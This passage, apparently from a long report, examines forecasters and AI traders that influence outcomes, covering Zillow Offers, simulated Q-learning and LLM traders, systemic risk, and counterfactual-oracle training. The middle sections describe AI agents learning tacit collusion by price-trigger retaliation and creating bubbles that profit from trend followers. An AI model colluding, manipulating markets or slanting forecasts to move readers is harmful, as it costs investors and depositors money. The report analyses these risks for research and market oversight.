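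This seems right for many questions. Alexander paid FutureSearch $8 to estimate the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Its system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave a range of 5% to 10%. None of them had an obvious way to profit from misleading him.

The remark is less convincing when a firm trades on the event it is forecasting. Alexander's post itself describes both firms' trading profits. A position can affect the AI's forecasts even if the AI doesn't want money. A developer could train it on trading profits, or let it see the firm's holdings before it answers. Staff could also publish only the forecasts that favour those holdings, so readers would see a slanted selection even though each forecast was honest.

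There is no evidence that FutureSearch or Preseen has done any of this. An honest firm's holdings will normally agree with its forecasts, because it has good reason to bet against an event when the market price is above its own estimate. FutureSearch lists its holdings beside its forecasts, which at least lets readers see the conflict of interest. A second firm's forecast is also a useful check, unless both firms hold the same position or rely on the same underlying model.

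### Traders who can change the outcome

Traders can affect an event through their actions as well as their published forecasts. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the examples of a market on terrorist attacks, which might reward terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product launch, which might reward sabotage. The paper identifies all the proper scoring rules under which no forecaster gains by harming the market's sponsor.

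Under the ordinary Brier score, for example, a forecaster who has published an 80% chance of a bank run scores better if the run happens, and so has a reason to start one. Suppose the sponsor adds a one-point bonus if the bank survives. The forecaster then does at least as well without a run, whatever the forecast. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, it doesn't distort the forecast of someone who can't influence the event.

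This bonus is itself a position, equivalent to k = −1. If publication affects depositors, the system will therefore publish 16.7% when the real probability is 33.3%. The rule removes the reward for sabotage and leads to fewer runs, but makes the forecasts much less accurate.

Such rules are also expensive. Shi and colleagues show that, compared with a mechanism that ignores the problem, the sponsor may have to pay an amount that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. In an ordinary bet, one trader's loss pays for another's gain, which costs the sponsor little but means that one of them wants the bank run to happen. If every trader is to prefer that the bank survives, the sponsor has to pay for their stakes.

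*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers forecasters who care about the decision that follows from their forecast. A mayor plans to move a ceremony indoors if the chance of rain is above some threshold, and the weather forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall. Suppose the threshold is 40% and the booking is worth 0.01 Brier points to the forecaster. Exaggerating by ten percentage points worsens the expected Brier score by 0.1², or 0.01, so the forecaster has a reason to report just above 40% whenever the honest forecast is between 30% and 40%. Even a small stake can therefore change a decision when the honest forecast is close to the threshold.

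Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, a payment that combines with the forecaster's own stake to form a proper scoring rule. For the bank-run system, the developer would deduct any gain on the contracts from the system's reward, which requires knowing about the contracts. In the running example, missing a holding with k = 0.5 leaves the forecast 8.3 points higher than it would be without the holding. Boutilier proves more generally that limited uncertainty about the stake allows only limited misreporting.

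### When the traders decide the result together

Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game* studies a market in which the traders determine the outcome. Alice and Bob each have private evidence, and each will cast a vote of 0 or 1. A contract pays the average of the two votes. Alice trades first, and Bob may trade after her. A proper scoring rule rewards each of them for moving the price closer to the result. If Bob doesn't trade, he votes according to his evidence.

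If Bob is likely to trade, he and Alice can both profit by settling on the same result without speaking to each other. Under a Brier-type rule with a starting price of 50 cents, Alice can move the price to 25 cents and later vote 0. This leaves Bob just enough profit to make it worth his while to push the price to zero and vote 0 too. Together they take the largest possible payment from the market's sponsor, and Alice gets three quarters of it. The final price matches their votes exactly, but Bob's vote no longer depends on his evidence.

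If Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice sets the price to her honest expectation of the average vote, and others may be able to work out her evidence from that price. For example, when Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's evidence favours a vote of 1, her price is honest only if Bob is at least 95% likely not to trade.

Two voters who each control half the result are an extreme case, and Chakraborty and Das expect weaker incentives when each person has little influence. A bank has thousands of depositors, most of whom don't trade on prediction markets. But an AI system that many depositors follow could have far more influence than any one of them.

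A recent study of Polymarket suggests that traders sometimes influence the outcomes of their bets. It covers contracts that pay one dollar if the price of bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. According to Webull, a trading platform, the researchers describe people who buy contracts on a rise and then buy bitcoin on the exchange Binance in the last seconds of the period. *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the researchers found unusual bitcoin trading when these contracts settled.

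The study's evidence is indirect. It consists of the timing of trades, the concentration of profits and the reversal of prices after settlement. Four Pillars, a research firm, notes that the study can't show what any trader intended and doesn't establish manipulation in the legal sense. The contracts in the study also depend on a price that one large order can move, so they are much easier to influence than a contract on an election.

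### Prices that change firms' decisions

A trader may be able to change an event through the market price alone. In ordinary trading models, someone who sells shares without any information doesn't profit, because selling pushes the price down and buying the shares back pushes it up. Goldstein and Guembel (2008) show in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* that such selling can be profitable when a firm's managers learn from its share price.

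Suppose a firm is considering a project that will gain $30 million if demand is strong and lose $20 million if it is weak. The two are equally likely, so the project is worth $5 million on average. The managers know that some traders have better information about demand, and they will cancel the project if they infer from the share price that the chance of strong demand is below 40%.

A speculator with no information can now borrow shares and sell them, a practice called short selling. The falling price looks like bad news, so the managers cancel the project, which is worth $5 million on average, and the speculator buys the shares back at a lower price. The speculator also benefits because the shares are slightly overpriced from the start. The market price includes some value for the information that informed traders might pass on to the managers, but this speculator knows that its own trades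 contain none.

This manipulation works only through selling. An uninformed trader who buys shares may persuade the managers to go ahead with a bad project, which lowers the value of those shares. Prediction markets lack this protection, since anyone can buy contracts on either outcome. In the running example, the system could profit by frightening depositors or by reassuring them.

Goldstein and Guembel's result requires managers to take the falling price seriously enough to cancel the project. They are most likely to do so when its average value is low, its outcome is very uncertain, or traders often know something that managers do not. An AI firm with a good trading record would fit the last condition well, because managers would have more reason to believe its sales reflected real information.

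Feedback can also discourage traders from selling on real bad news. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2015) point out in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage* that such sales may help managers avoid a mistake. The firm's value then falls less than it would have, which reduces the profit from selling. Investors may therefore keep bad news to themselves, so prices reflect it more slowly than good news. An AI forecaster that had bet on a firm's failure would have the same reason to stay silent about a problem that managers could still fix.

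### The case of Zillow Offers

Zillow is the best-known company to publish an automated estimate and trade in the same market. Its Zillow Offers business was an iBuyer, which made quick cash offers for homes, renovated them and resold them. In February 2021, Zillow began using its automated estimate, the Zestimate, as its initial cash offer for some homes.

The business grew quickly. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 but sold only 3,032. On 18 October the company stopped signing new contracts to buy homes, citing limited capacity to renovate them, and on 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers.

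News reports often confuse the sums involved. Michigan Public, for example, describes a $304 million write-down as the programme's loss for the quarter. The write-down, which reduced the recorded value of homes that Zillow expected to sell for less than they had cost, was only part of that loss. The figures below come from Zillow's third-quarter results (Zillow, 2021) and its annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*).

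| Zillow's Homes segment | Third quarter of 2021 | Whole of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Write-down of homes | $304 million | $407.9 million |
| Loss before tax | $422 million | $881.5 million |

The third-quarter write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home Zillow bought in that quarter, or 8% of its average sale price that year. But even without the mistakes of 2021, Zillow Offers was not yet profitable. The write-downs account for less than half of the segment's loss for that year. The segment had also lost $320 million in 2020, or about $60,000 for each home sold, compared with $57,000 in 2021.

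### Did Zillow simply forecast prices badly?

Zillow says its home buying business failed because it could not predict home prices. According to Fortune (2021), chief executive Rich Barton said the business depended on accurately forecasting prices three to six months ahead. This is harder than estimating what a home would sell for today, which is what the Zestimate does. In a letter to shareholders quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company said its forecasts had missed in both directions by more than it had thought possible.

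The Zestimate was also a risky starting point for an offer. Zillow's annual report gives a median error of 7.26% for homes that were not on the market, so half of these estimates were off by more than that. Zillow could adjust an offer after learning more about a home, but iBuyers typically resold homes for only about 5% more than they paid, which left little room for mistakes.

Bank of America's analysis of more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and put up for sale supports this explanation. According to Kahn (2021), in *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, the bank concluded that Zillow had overpaid so much in some cities that even a mild cooling of the market would hurt the company. Renovation delays made this worse by giving prices more time to move away from the forecast.

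Bad forecasts explain the write-downs well, but not why the business had lost slightly more per home sold in 2020. A company that has overpaid may also prefer to blame an unpredictable market.

### Did sellers know more than the algorithm?

An algorithm can be right on average and still lose money on its purchases. Suppose Zillow values ten similar homes at $400,000 each. Five are worth $420,000, and five are worth $380,000 because of problems the algorithm can't see. If Zillow offers $400,000 for each, the owners of the better homes refuse and the others accept, which economists call adverse selection. Zillow then loses $20,000 on every home it buys.

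*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found signs of this problem among iBuyers in general. A home's recorded features, location and time of sale explained over 80% of the variation in prices for homes that iBuyers traded, but only 68% for other homes. The rest depends partly on things a seller knows about but an algorithm may miss, such as the view or a neglected house next door. iBuyers avoided the quarter of homes that were hardest to price, and they earned their lowest returns on homes that were difficult to price.

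iBuyers protected themselves by paying about 3.6% less than other buyers paid for comparable homes, or about $9,000 less on a typical home. Sellers accepted the discount to avoid a normal sale, which took around 90 days. In a very active market, owners of good homes can sell quickly on their own and have less reason to accept a discount. In a mathematical model of the housing market by Buchak and colleagues, iBuyers then attract mostly owners of homes with hidden problems.

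This result may help explain Zillow's bad year, because American homes were selling unusually fast in 2021. Zillow was also expanding rapidly, which would have made it harder to be selective. But most of the evidence on individual sales predates 2021 and covers several companies. Nobody outside Zillow has shown how much of its write-down came from hidden defects and how much from a general error in its price forecasts.

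Adverse selection also makes ordinary forecasting errors more expensive. If the Zestimate is too high for some homes and too low for others, sellers are more likely to accept the offers that are too high. A forecaster that offers to buy at its published estimates therefore loses money steadily, even if its errors are random.

### Did Zillow's estimates and purchases feed back into its prices?

Feedback is a possible explanation because Zillow's purchases could have affected its later estimates. If Zillow overpaid for a home, the sale price could raise the Zestimates of similar homes nearby. Higher Zestimates would then raise Zillow's initial offers, and ordinary buyers and sellers might follow the Zestimates too.

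Some evidence supports parts of this account. Buchak and colleagues found that prices rose and homes sold faster after iBuyers entered a market, even in sales that did not involve an iBuyer. But they explain this with a model in which homes become easier to sell, not one in which errors spread from one estimate to the next. According to Zillow's annual report, a 2021 upgrade made the Zestimate respond faster to market trends, which could have strengthened any feedback.

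Zillow's purchases probably made little difference, judging by a rough calculation. Suppose every Zestimate in a city is 10% too high, and iBuyers pay exactly the Zestimate and make 6% of all purchases, their share in Phoenix in 2018. Suppose also that other sale prices rise by 15% of the error, the reliance that Malik and Manzoor estimated. Average sale prices would then rise by about 2%. If Zestimates responded to sale prices as strongly as Malik and Manzoor ever measured, the next ones would be about 1.7% too high, compared with 1.2% without iBuyers. The purchases add less than half a percentage point, and the error shrinks quickly in either case.

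The loop could have been stronger in neighbourhoods where Zillow bought a much larger share of homes. The figures for reliance on the Zestimate also predate its use as a cash offer, and people may have taken it more seriously once Zillow was willing to buy at that price.

Zillow also had conflicting interests in its own estimates. It gained from low Zestimates when buying a home, because a higher one meant a higher initial offer, and from high Zestimates once it owned the home. The gain from inflating an estimate would have been modest. If a 1% higher Zestimate raises the sale price by 0.155%, an estimate 5% too high would add about $3,000 to the price of a typical Zillow home, a tenth of the average write-down. Nothing in Zillow's filings or in these studies suggests that it inflated its estimates. It also had a strong reason not to, because its advertising business relied on people's trust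 in the website and, according to Fortune (2022), was the only profitable part of the company in 2021.

Poor price forecasts therefore remain the best-supported explanation for the write-downs, and adverse selection probably added to them. Feedback is a plausible mechanism with evidence from other settings, but no published study appears to have tested it with Zillow's purchases. A researcher could test this by recalculating past Zestimates without the homes Zillow bought and checking whether the original estimates had drifted furthest from later sale prices where Zillow bought the most.

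## What happens when many AI agents trade in markets they influence?

AI systems that trade in the same market learn from prices that the others have already moved. In simulations, such systems have learned to compete less with one another and to inflate price bubbles, without being designed to do either. There is much less evidence from real markets.

### Why orders move prices

A market maker is a firm that buys from anyone who wants to sell and sells to anyone who wants to buy. When buyers outnumber sellers, it raises the price, partly because its own stock is shrinking and partly because the buyers may know something it doesn't. An order's price impact is the change in price it causes. In the economist Albert Kyle's influential 1985 model, the price rises in proportion to net purchases. A market is liquid if even large orders have little impact.

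Suppose a contract on a bank run costs 40 cents, and two AI traders, A and B, know that the probability of a run is 50%. Every 1,000 contracts they buy raises the price by one cent, and both traders pay the final price.

| A buys | B buys | Final price | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 45 cents | $125 | $125 |
| 3,750 | 2,500 | 46.25 cents | $141 | $94 |
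| 3,333 | 3,333 | 46.7 cents | $111 | $111 |

The two traders earn the most in total if each buys 2,500 contracts. But either could then earn $16 more by buying 3,750, which would reduce the other's profit. If each considers only its own profit, they end up buying 3,333 each, and both earn less than if they had bought 2,500. Their competition raises the price from 45 cents to 46.7 cents, which is closer to the true probability and so helps anyone who reads the price as a probability. With nine competing traders, the price would reach 49 cents.

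AI traders can learn to allow for their own price impact. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, trained AI investors by reinforcement learning in a simulated market with realistic patterns in returns. The AI investors behaved broadly like an ideal trader who already knew how the market worked, although they fell short of that ideal in some conditions.

### How algorithms learn to hold back

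*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether AI traders would learn to restrain their orders without any agreement. The simulated market has two AI speculators, which are told exactly what an asset will be worth at the end of the round. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and another group of investors ignores the news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price to keep both its pricing errors and its own holdings small. Each round has a new asset, so the speculators meet repeatedly but never carry a holding into the next round.

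Each speculator uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with a score for each possible order in each situation. A situation consists of the last round's price and asset value and the current asset value. With 15 possible orders, the table has 46,500 entries. After each order, the algorithm moves the score for that order in that situation 1% of the way towards the profit it has just made plus the estimated value of its new situation. It chooses orders at random at first and relies more and more on the scores later. The two algorithms can't communicate and have no information about each other except through prices.

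With little noise trading, the speculators earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. That is most of the possible gain, since two traders who coordinate perfectly earn only 12.5% more than two who compete ($125 rather than $111 in the example).

Retaliation kept these profits high. When the researchers forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for a single round, it earned more and the other earned less. In the next round both traded aggressively, and both earned less than usual. In the bank-run example, a trader that stops cooperating gains $16 once, but each later round of competition costs it $14, so two rounds of retaliation make the move unprofitable.

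The researchers also moved the price with an unexpected order. When that order was 0.25% as large as a speculator's average order, the speculators did not react. When it was 2.5% as large, both traded aggressively in the next round, and they responded about as strongly to an order of 15%. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, because traders retaliate when the price crosses some threshold, whatever the cause. When the researchers hid the last round's price from the algorithms, the extra profit disappeared. This is strong evidence that the algorithms used the price to monitor each other.

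The algorithms reach this outcome without reasoning about each other. Large orders earn more while the other algorithm is still trading at random, so both come to favour them. Once both always place large orders, those orders earn little, and the scores the algorithms give them gradually fall. Through occasional experiments, the algorithms then learn that small orders earn more after a round in which the price moved only moderately. When both place small orders in that situation, the price again moves moderately and the situation repeats. After a big price move, large orders remain the better choice, so an algorithm that breaks the pattern with a large order is punished by large orders from the other.

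### Holding back by mistake

When there is a lot of noise trading, the price reveals little about the other speculator's order, and the retaliation stops. Profits still stay above the competitive level because of an error in how the algorithms learn.

Suppose an algorithm places a large buy order and the noise traders happen to buy as well. The price jumps, the algorithm loses heavily, and it scores large orders so low that it rarely places them again. If the noise traders happen to sell, the algorithm makes an unusually large profit and scores large orders too highly, but it keeps placing them and later results correct the score. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. Large orders are more exposed to luck, so both algorithms end up placing small ones, and each profits from the other doing so.

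Dou and colleagues call the retaliation "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity". They accept that the learning error may not count as collusion under a stricter definition, because no speculator punishes another. Both have similar effects on the market. When speculators earn more above the competitive level, the market is less liquid, and its prices reveal less about the asset's value and are further from it. The extra profit is smallest at intermediate levels of noise, and it generally shrinks as the number of speculators rises from two to nine.

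The other investors would lose most of this money even if the speculators competed. In the simulation with little noise, each speculator earned about 54 units per round, and the investors who ignored the news lost 108. Collusion raised profits by about 10%, so it accounts for only about 10 of the 108 units. The speculators earned the rest because they knew what the asset was worth.

The training took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second, 50 billion rounds would take almost 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues argue that trading firms train their algorithms in simulated markets, where rounds take little time. But the two speculators in the experiment learned by adjusting to each other, and a firm that trains its algorithm privately does not have its rival's algorithm to train against. Retaliation may be hard to learn without that rival. The learning error seems more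 likely than retaliation to arise in private training, because an algorithm can become too cautious on its own.

A firm could still gain by replacing a cautious algorithm with a better one. In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues argued that firms are unlikely to do this because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would fall. That argument is circular, because it assumes the restraint it is meant to explain. A firm that expected to stay ahead for even a few months would have a good reason to upgrade.

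### How planning agents create bubbles

Each asset in these experiments lasted only one round, so speculators could not buy it, push up its price and sell it later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market where speculators can do this. The market has a few informed speculators, trend followers who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs who bet against wrong prices but can trade only limited amounts.

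The algorithms are also more capable. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) calls the earlier version "reactive" because it only responds to past results. The new version has a planning module that predicts how today's trades will affect later situations. When the asset's value rises, the speculators buy together and push the price above the new value. Trend followers then buy too, and the speculators sell to them at a profit as the price returns to that value. Goldstein's slides call the end of the episode a "crash-like reversal". The speculators can also create a negative bubble by pushing the price too low.

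A simplified example shows when this is profitable. Suppose a share is worth $100, each 1,000 shares bought raise the price by $1, and everyone who trades in a round gets the final price. The AI traders buy 4,000 shares at $104. In the next round, trend followers buy 1,500 shares for every dollar the price has just risen, or 6,000 in all, while the AI traders sell their 4,000. The price rises to $106, so the AI traders make $8,000. The trend followers have paid $106 for shares worth $100 and stand to lose $36,000. Most of that goes to the others who sold during the bubble.

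If the trend followers had bought only 500 shares for every dollar the price rose, the price would have fallen to $102 and the AI traders would have lost $8,000. The scheme is profitable only if the followers' purchases move the price by more than the rise that attracted them. This fits Dou's finding that the speculators converge on destabilising strategies when trend following is strong. Arbitrageurs with plenty of money would prevent the scheme from working by selling as the price rose. If their sales halved the price impact, the AI traders would buy at $102 and sell at $101.50.

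Dou gives two reasons why such a scheme should be hard to coordinate. Once a large bubble forms, each speculator does better by abandoning the plan, for example by selling before the others do. And if a speculator fails to do its part at the start, no large bubble forms, so the others have little means of punishing it. The algorithms overcame both problems by using a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating.

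*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) supports part of this result with theory. Economists had already shown that rational speculators may amplify the trades of trend followers. The paper derives the same effect for learning agents that trade against a pricing formula instead of a human market maker. Whether the agents learn to do this can depend on where their learning starts. The paper also finds that market makers' liquidity can collapse when conditions pass a threshold, and that returning to that threshold is not enough to restore it.

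Readers who buy when an AI firm raises its published forecast could play the same part as the trend followers.

### When many systems make the same error

AI traders can also destabilise a market without any strategy, if they rely on similar models and are wrong at the same time. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model how much this adds to losses in a crash. Their central quantity is

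r = φρβ / λ

where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how similar the AI systems' signals are, β is how strongly prices feed back into the values that the systems are trying to predict, and λ is price impact. Losses in rare, severe episodes are then larger by the factor

M = 1 / (1 − r)

The second formula adds up repeated rounds of feedback. An initial loss of $100 causes a further loss of r × $100, then r² × $100, and so on. The total is the initial loss multiplied by a factor that grows faster and faster as r approaches one, from 2 when r is 0.5 to 10 when r is 0.9. The running example has the same structure. Its feedback strength of 0.2 gives a factor of 1.25, which raises the 30% chance of a run after a forecast of zero to the fixed point of 37.5%.

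In this model, φ, ρ and β multiply each other, so widespread use of AI adds nothing to crash losses if the systems' errors are unrelated or if prices don't affect the underlying values. Shared errors without feedback make prices more volatile, but M stays at 1. This feedback includes retraining on prices that earlier predictions have moved.

Meng and Chen estimate the three quantities from market data, largely the share holdings that American institutions report every quarter.

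| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of institutions using AI, φ | about 0.70 | how far institutions' holdings have converged |
| Similarity of AI signals, ρ | about 0.60 | how closely the returns of AI-using institutions agree |
| Feedback strength, β | about 0.28 | how long gaps between price and fundamental value last |

From these they derive an r of 0.15 to 0.35, and therefore an M of 1.18 to 1.54. AI would then make losses in severe episodes 18% to 54% larger.

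The estimate of β is the weakest part. Prices can stay away from fundamental values for many reasons, such as a shortage of traders willing to bet against them, so a lasting gap doesn't show that AI predictions caused it. Meng and Chen acknowledge this and say a causal estimate would require an outside event that disrupts AI predictions. A long outage at a major AI provider would be one. The estimate of φ has a similar weakness, because holdings can also converge when more institutions follow the same share index.

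The role of price impact, λ, is also hard to interpret. The three estimates multiply to 0.118, so the range for r implies that λ lies between about 0.34 and 0.78, and the choice of λ matters as much as the other estimates. In the model, λ falls as more institutions adopt AI, which Meng and Chen describe as a loss of market depth. But by their own definition, a lower λ means that orders move the price less, so the market is deeper. A higher λ also reduces the damage from a shared error in the formula, although one would expect more damage where orders move prices more. The model is useful for showing how adoption, similarity and feedback reinforce each other, but the 18% to 54% range illustrates that mechanism rather than measuring its size.

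Meng and Chen also argue that dependence on AI could arrive suddenly and be hard to reverse. If institutions feel pressure to use the same tools as their peers, a small increase in that pressure can lead most of them to adopt AI. Their staff then lose practice in making their own judgements. Even if the pressure later falls to its old level, the institutions may keep using AI because their staff's judgement has become worse.

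### Language models as traders

The firms that now sell AI forecasts use language models, which learn very differently from Q-learning algorithms. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran a classic economics experiment with 14 language models. In each market, 20 copies of one model trade shares for 20 periods. Each agent starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% interest per period, and each share pays an average dividend of 0.7 per period. The experimenters buy back all shares at a fixed price at the end. A share is therefore always worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 units, and the agents have enough information to calculate this.

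The agents both trade and forecast, and they earn five units for each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price. These bonuses could total about 315 units by the end, while an agent's starting wealth would normally have grown to about 414. The agents therefore have a considerable stake in predictable prices as well as profitable trades. But their forecasts are private, so they can influence the price only through their orders.

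On average across all the models, prices rose above 14 and later fell back, as they do when people take part. But the models differed enormously from one another.

| Model used by all 20 traders | Typical gap between price and value |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 |

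The gaps are square roots of the mean squared errors that Ouyang and Sui report. A gap of 10 units is very large for a share worth 14. The two Llama models are the same size and come from the same maker, so an ordinary update can apparently make a bubble-prone model trade sensibly, or perhaps do the reverse. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and their successors may trade differently.

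Bubbles formed because the agents expected recent price changes to continue. After a 10% price rise, they forecast a return over the next ten periods about six percentage points higher than they otherwise would have. They then bought shares, acting on their forecasts much more consistently than human investors, who often fail to act on their stated expectations. These purchases raised the price in the next period, which seemed to confirm the forecasts. The forecasts were self-fulfilling for the price, but they had no effect on the dividends or the share's real value.

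Mixing models helped only sometimes. When 12 DeepSeek V3 agents traded with 12 GPT-4o mini agents, prices stayed much closer to 14 than when GPT-4o mini agents traded alone. In some other pairs, the mixed market did about as badly as a market of only the more bubble-prone model. Mixing models therefore doesn't guarantee stability, since sensible traders may follow the others into a bubble.

Ouyang and Sui also made bubbles smaller by instructing the agents to avoid particular biases, and larger by encouraging those biases. A firm could do the same with its own trading agents at almost no cost. However, the language models' training data probably included descriptions of this famous experiment, a problem the researchers acknowledge. A model that prices the share perfectly may be reproducing the known answer, and would not necessarily do as well with a real share, whose value nobody knows.

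### AI investors in a run

Investors in a fund can face the same problem as a bank's depositors. Suppose 100 people have each put $1 into a fund. Anyone who leaves today gets $1 back, but the fund has to sell assets at a 20% discount to pay them. The remaining assets will grow by 10%. If nobody leaves, everyone gets $1.10. If 40 people leave, the fund has to sell $50 of assets to pay them $40, and the other 60 share $55, or 92 cents each. Staying is better only if fewer than 27 people leave.

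*Ex Machina* places AI investors in an established model of this situation and finds that the result depends on the type of AI. According to a Stanford Digital Economy Lab Q&A (2025), Q-learning investors tend to act together, but often make the wrong choice, such as withdrawing early. Language models stay closer to what economic theory recommends, and with them runs become more likely only gradually as the fund's assets become harder to sell. However, language models' group behaviour is harder to predict because they form different beliefs about what will happen.

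The learning error that Dou and colleagues found may help explain the early withdrawals. An algorithm that stays in the fund and suffers a heavy loss may rarely try staying again. That kind of caution raised both speculators' profits in the trading experiments, but in a fund it can cause the run that every investor wants to avoid.

This matters for published forecasts if depositors let AI agents manage their savings. If the agents all start withdrawing at the same forecast chance of a run, the response function would jump suddenly, and there might be no correct forecast. The chance of a run would be easier to forecast if the agents reacted more gradually. The publisher would therefore need to know which kind of agent depositors are using.

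### From simulations to real markets

Goldstein argues that simulations are currently the best method because market data don't show which traders use which algorithms, and the mathematics of many interacting learning algorithms is too difficult to solve. He also thinks that results from AI experiments carry over to real markets more easily than results from human experiments, because people may change their behavior when they are in a laboratory and algorithms do not.

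This argument is good for the algorithm but not for the market around it. The same Q-learning code colludes by retaliation, colludes by mistake or loses most of its extra profit, depending on the amount of noise and the number of rivals. A simulation can show that collusion without communication is possible and which conditions favour it. Researchers would need to know how many real markets meet those conditions to say how common such collusion is. The argument is also weaker for language models because they may well recognise a famous experiment.

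Real markets will also include human traders for some time. Goldstein expects them to keep an advantage in many cases because they have sources of information that algorithms lack, even if AI is better at learning from prices.

Dou and colleagues cite field evidence from a 2024 study by Chen, Peng and Zhou, which found that AI-driven strategies profit mainly at the expense of small investors who trade on patterns in past prices. Similarly, in the simulation, most of the speculators' gains come from investors who ignore the news. The study's finding is evidence of skilled trading, but it does not show that the AI traders coordinate.

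Meng and Chen offer the most direct test of shared errors, using 99.5 million holdings reported by 10,957 institutions between 2013 and 2024. If AI-using institutions depend on similar signals, their returns should stay close together in a crisis. If borrowing makes crises worse, returns should spread out, because institutions pay down their debts at different speeds. Among AI users, the spread of returns in stressed periods was 1.08 times the spread in calm ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among other institutions, the ratio was 1.41.

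The result fits their model, but the test is weak. The data cover few crises, and quarterly reports can't show what institutions did during a one-day crash. Similar returns also don't show that AI increased anyone's losses.

Individual episodes are at best suggestive evidence that many systems can make the same mistake at once. Meng and Chen mention the 12.4% fall in Japan's Nikkei index on one day in August 2024, after a modest change in interest rates, and a 67% jump in the shares of the ride-hailing company Lyft because of a typing error. The Lyft case is more convincing, since the price moved almost instantly. The Nikkei's fall has another good explanation, which is that many investors had borrowed cheaply in yen and had to sell when the cost of those loans rose.

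AI traders that learn from their own results already exist. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. The simulations also suggest how collusion would appear in an exchange's records. After a price jump with no news behind it, the same few traders would place unusually aggressive orders for a round or two, earn less than usual, and then go back to smaller orders.

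## How should a system that forecasts and acts be trained?

A forecaster gains from its influence only if its reward depends on what happens after people read its forecasts. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove this dependence, most of them for a system whose only reward is its forecasting score. Most of the proposals fail if the system also trades and its trading income counts towards its training.

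### Grading only unread forecasts

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which learns only from forecasts that nobody read. After the system produces a forecast, a random draw decides whether to withhold it. If the forecast is withheld, an automatic grader waits for the outcome and applies a proper scoring rule. Otherwise the system receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people see the forecast. The reward is

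I × S(outcome, forecast)

where S is the score and I is 1 for withheld forecasts and 0 for all others.

The system gets no reward when people read its forecast, so it has no incentive to calm or frighten them. It scores best by giving its honest estimate of how likely the event is if nobody reads the forecast. This holds however capable the system is, provided it can't tamper with the grader.

Most readers want to know what will happen once the forecast is published. If 30% of the banks in the running example suffer runs when the system publishes nothing, it learns to publish 30%, and 36% of the banks then suffer runs. Armstrong and O'Rourke produced the same kind of gap with 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody read the forecast. When investors read it, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural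 network learned to forecast perfectly what the companies would earn if nobody read the forecast, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without readers earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the training doesn't reward the network for finding it.

A warning should predict what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that turn out wrong because someone acted on them. For example, a central bank deciding whether to step in needs to know what will happen if nobody does. A depositor, however, needs a forecast that accounts for how other depositors will react to it.

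The method also requires many forecasts. To estimate, within three percentage points, how often runs happen when nobody reads the forecast, a developer needs about 930 withheld cases. At a withholding rate of 1%, that takes 93,000 forecasts. Events from before the system had readers provide unread cases without any withholding, but they become dated. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* offers a design that withholds forecasts only in the system's internal model of the world. People can then read every forecast, but the developer can check that model only by withholding some real ones.

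Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is withheld. The first would then be rewarded for forecasting a world in which people read the second's answer. FutureSearch and Preseen both publish forecasts, so if both cover the same event, neither can create a case in which people read no forecast just by withholding its own.

Their other design restricts an oracle to a short list of safe answers. This prevents hidden messages, but a probability is already a very short answer, and publishing one can still start a bank run. They acknowledge that this design is least suited to questions where giving an answer makes it likely to come true.

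Trading undermines counterfactual training in two ways. If the system buys contracts based on a withheld forecast, the price rises and people can infer the forecast from the price. If profits on published forecasts count towards the reward, the system again gains from influencing readers. A firm could still trade on the published forecasts, but it couldn't use the results to train the forecaster.

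### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

Retraining a forecaster on recorded outcomes does not reward it for influencing outcomes, and in the running example retraining leads to the honest forecast of 37.5%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, gradual training also leads to correct forecasts if each step treats the current outcome probabilities as fixed.

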